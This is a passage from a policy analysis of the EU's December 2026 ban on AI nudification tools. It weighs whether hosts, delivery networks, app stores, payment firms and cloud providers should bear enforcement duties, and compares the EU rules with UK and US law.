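| Agora and Indicator, December 2026 | 10 most visited | Cloudflare on all 10 | Sign-in on 8 |

The samples differ, so the rise from five Cloudflare customers to ten may not be a trend, but the same few companies appear in every count.

A company with a large market share may still have little power over its customers. Google issues the encryption certificates for 58% of ISD's sites, and Let's Encrypt, another free service, issues them for 31%. A site that lost one could switch to the other almost immediately. A site that loses Cloudflare may stay online without its protection. WordPress told Cole that it is open-source software and hosts nothing. Farid replied that WordPress.com, a separate business, does host websites.

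ISD found no sign that the suppliers know they serve nudification sites. Google told Cole that it could not investigate without the domain names. Researchers often withhold those names to avoid advertising the sites, and Indicator gives its full list only to paying members. A notice-based duty would achieve little unless someone sent these lists to the suppliers privately.

### What happened when suppliers cut sites off

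The best-known case is MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes that closed in May 2025, saying that a critical service provider had permanently ended its service. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined activity on three other websites before and after the closure. They used other pornographic sections of each site to estimate how much the deepfake sections would have grown without it. One site had on average 737 more posts a week than expected, and the adult request board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, had 3,294 more.

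Users moving from MrDeepfakes would probably not explain all of the growth on other sites. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, so its users would have had to become several times more active to account for the growth. On the site with 737 extra posts, the increase also began in March, before the closure. The US House of Representatives passed a bill against such images a week before MrDeepfakes closed, and the researchers cannot separate the effects of the two events. Their study gives only weak evidence that the closure made things worse, but good evidence that closing one large site does not shrink the whole market.

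Research on extremist websites is more encouraging. *Bad Gateway*, by the ADL, an American organisation that combats antisemitism, reports that a site's popularity can fall immediately after a supplier drops it, and sometimes never recovers. This doesn't contradict the other study, because a site can lose most of its visitors to its competitors.

Delivery networks have leverage over the sites they protect from hostile traffic. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes the campaign to make Cloudflare drop Kiwi Farms, a forum notorious for harassment. Campaigners expected that hostile traffic would make the forum unreachable without Cloudflare's protection. Cloudflare dropped it in September 2022, but the forum came back with other suppliers. Withdrawing protection is a troubling model for regulation because it works only if somebody illegally attacks the site.

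Operators of nudification sites prepare for losing a supplier. ISD examined 28 sites and found at least 12 groups that appeared to share an operator across several domains. The usual software also lets operators change hosts quickly. ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* found that new versions soon replace the tools that companies remove.

App stores are harder to replace. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, found 55 nudifier apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store. ISD still found many in March, but the same searches returned none in June. ISD warns that ordinary photo editors and face-swap apps, which aren't marketed as nudifiers, can do the same thing.

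Payment firms fall somewhere in between. On some sites, ISD found a familiar card payment page that converted the money into cryptocurrency behind the scenes, which makes it harder for card companies to see what the payments are for. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, switched to cryptocurrency after its payment firms withdrew. Blocking payments also doesn't stop free samples. According to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026), an email address is enough to get the first few pictures.

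The evidence for imposing duties is stronger for app stores and search engines than for storage firms, because an operator can replace a storage firm in an afternoon. None of these companies can stop someone who runs an open-weight model on a home computer.

### Who profits, and who knows

Indicator's first review estimated the sites' revenue at up to $36 million a year. Suppliers get some of it, but in different ways. According to Indicator, Meta ran at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudification tools between 10 September and late 2025. Indicator's total for the year is more than 25,000. Meta sells each of these advertisements, has rules against them and can read them before they appear, so it is fair to expect Meta to know what it is promoting.

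Profit alone is a poor reason to hold a storage firm liable, since an electricity company profits from the same customer. Profit is a stronger reason when the firm earns extra from the harmful part of the customer's business or has looked at that part. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly in the case about Google and gambling videos.

### What a duty to check would involve

A duty to search every stored file for deepfakes would conflict with the DSA's ban on general monitoring. It would also be useless where the customer encrypts the files with its own key, and it would require a processor to read data that its customer expects it to keep confidential.

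Supporters can reply that checking a customer is different from checking its files. A site that offers to undress women usually advertises this on its home page, so a host could find out in a minute without opening any files. This is a good answer for openly abusive sites, but it doesn't help the woman in failure A, because the image app looks like any other photo editor and would pass the check.

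A duty backed by liability could also harm lawful customers. The storage firm may be unable to remove one picture without blocking the whole bucket. Suppose it earns €30,000 a year from the image app and could face a claim of €400,000. Even if all its fees were profit, it would do better to close the account once it thought the chance of such a claim that year was above 7.5%. Every user would then lose their pictures, even if there was a more than 90% chance that no claim would be made. The app company could move to another host, but only if its files were still available.

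Judging legality is also hard, because the AI Act's ban depends partly on whether a tool has adequate safeguards, which a host can't see from outside. Even specialists have trouble. Agora and Indicator tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of an invented woman, to avoid abusing a real one. No site refused the picture, but the test could not prove a breach because the ban protects identifiable people.

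Broad duties would also reach ordinary businesses. ISD's list of misused tools includes clothes-changing tools made for the fashion industry. A host that had to avoid every tool capable of undressing someone would have to turn away clothes shops and most general image generators. Schnurr has a similar worry about the AI Act's supplier rules.

A narrower duty avoids most of these problems. An authority, rather than the host, would decide that a service breaks the law, and every supplier in the EU would then have to stop serving it within a fixed time. Suppliers would also have to know who their business customers are. This would help because 80% of the domains ISD examined hid their owners' names in the public register. ISD could identify only 14 companies behind the 181 sites, and none had a simple registration in one country with transparent ownership.

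Authorities in the EU already have part of this power. The 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which also applies to AI systems, lets them order online services to restrict access to a website if there is no other effective way to end a serious risk. An authority has to identify the site and make the order, but it doesn't need a new law that makes hosts responsible for finding such sites.

### The first days of the ban

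Soon after the EU's ban on AI nudifiers took effect on 2 December 2026, news reports repeated that nine of the ten most popular nudifier sites were still online. The figure comes from a single analysis by Agora and Indicator. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, which Mantzarlis (2026) wrote with Benjamin Shultz of the Agora brief, explains that the two organisations checked the sites from Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. The ten sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide.

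Grüne (2026), a press release from two Green MEPs, repeats the count and adds that at least five of the ten sites accepted a mainstream payment method such as Visa or PayPal. It says five sites produced a free nude picture, while Mantzarlis says six. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) says Green MEPs commissioned the research, which neither of the other two mentions. The only site offline was governed by Estonian law, and it isn't clear why it went down.

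The count is credible but narrow. A site that can be reached from two countries on the first morning may still face action, and being reachable does not prove that a site breaks the law. But most of the sites mention consent only in a tick box or their terms, which is unlikely to count as a safeguard. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need to see how the sites process uploaded pictures, or test them with real photographs donated for the purpose.

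On the same day, the European Commission asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudification apps. These requests for information under the DSA did not accuse anyone of a breach. The choice of recipients fits the evidence, since app stores and search engines are hard to replace. But the Commission announced no requests to Cloudflare, Amazon, a domain registrar or a payment firm. A delivery network that serves all ten sites has no duty under the DSA to assess systemic risks.

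National authorities have to deal with most of the sites themselves, and some are not ready. According to Grüne, Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban. Wider duties for hosts would not solve this, because somebody would still have to enforce them.

### The UK and the US

| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudification tools | Banned under the AI Act, with fines for companies | Making or supplying one is a crime | The federal Take It Down Act punishes publishing the pictures and does not target the tools |
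| Deadline for removal | None fixed; a host must act promptly once it knows | 48 hours after someone reports the picture | 48 hours after a valid request |
| Who must remove | Any hosting service | Online services covered by the rules | Platforms that mainly offer users' content to the public |

The UK's Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026. In October the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on the new offences. An individual developer with no company to fine can still be prosecuted, but only if the police can find that person. Renting a server to the developer is hard to describe as supplying the tool, so the British offences probably don't settle the question about hosts either. The government has also planned guidance requiring internet providers to block sites that refuse to comply, according to the policy news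 service Digital Watch. Blocking works against offshore sites without their cooperation, though users can get round it with a VPN, which hides their location.

A 48-hour limit is clearer than "promptly", but it isn't always faster. In the example, the woman sent her first notice on Monday 1 March, so 48 hours would have ended on Wednesday, the day the storage firm blocked the bucket. When strangers are opening a picture, a host that waits until the last hour probably falls short of the EU standard. A limit would mainly help with slow companies, which can now argue about what "promptly" means. It would work best as a maximum, alongside the duty to act faster in urgent cases.

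No deadline starts until somebody finds the picture. *Mapping the Burden*, a Harvard white paper by Harlan and Jo (2026), describes reporting systems as opaque, inconsistent and burdensome for survivors. Both problems are good reasons to act against the tools themselves, and to block known copies automatically, as the UK plans to do. They support a duty on hosts only if hosts can find the tools more easily than the police or regulators can.

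### Cloud firms as intermediaries for AI regulators

Another proposal concerns powerful AI models rather than abusive pictures. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues argue that firms that rent out computing power should help enforce AI rules. These firms would secure the models on their machines, keep records for regulators, verify what customers report about their work, and cut off those who break the rules. The researchers point out that a cloud firm can often tell how much computing a customer has used, and whether the customer was training or running a model, without reading any confidential data.

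This method suits a rule that depends on the amount of computing used, such as the AI Act's threshold for models with systemic risk. It would hardly ever detect a nudification site, because running an image model takes few chips and the workload looks the same whatever the image shows. At least two of the sites in the December count sent photographs to a model labelled Qwen. Qwen is Alibaba's family of open-weight models, which any small host could run.

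Customers could also split a large job between several cloud firms, move it abroad or buy their own chips. The researchers acknowledge that the scheme would need international cooperation and must balance oversight against confidentiality. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the US order they used as a case study.

Another objection is that wider duties could harm competition. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computers to companies whose models compete with their own. If they had to verify their customers' work, they would learn more about their rivals and have an official reason to cut them off. A duty to keep records is easier to justify, provided that cloud firms hand over records only at a regulator's request and that a public authority decides whether to suspend a customer.
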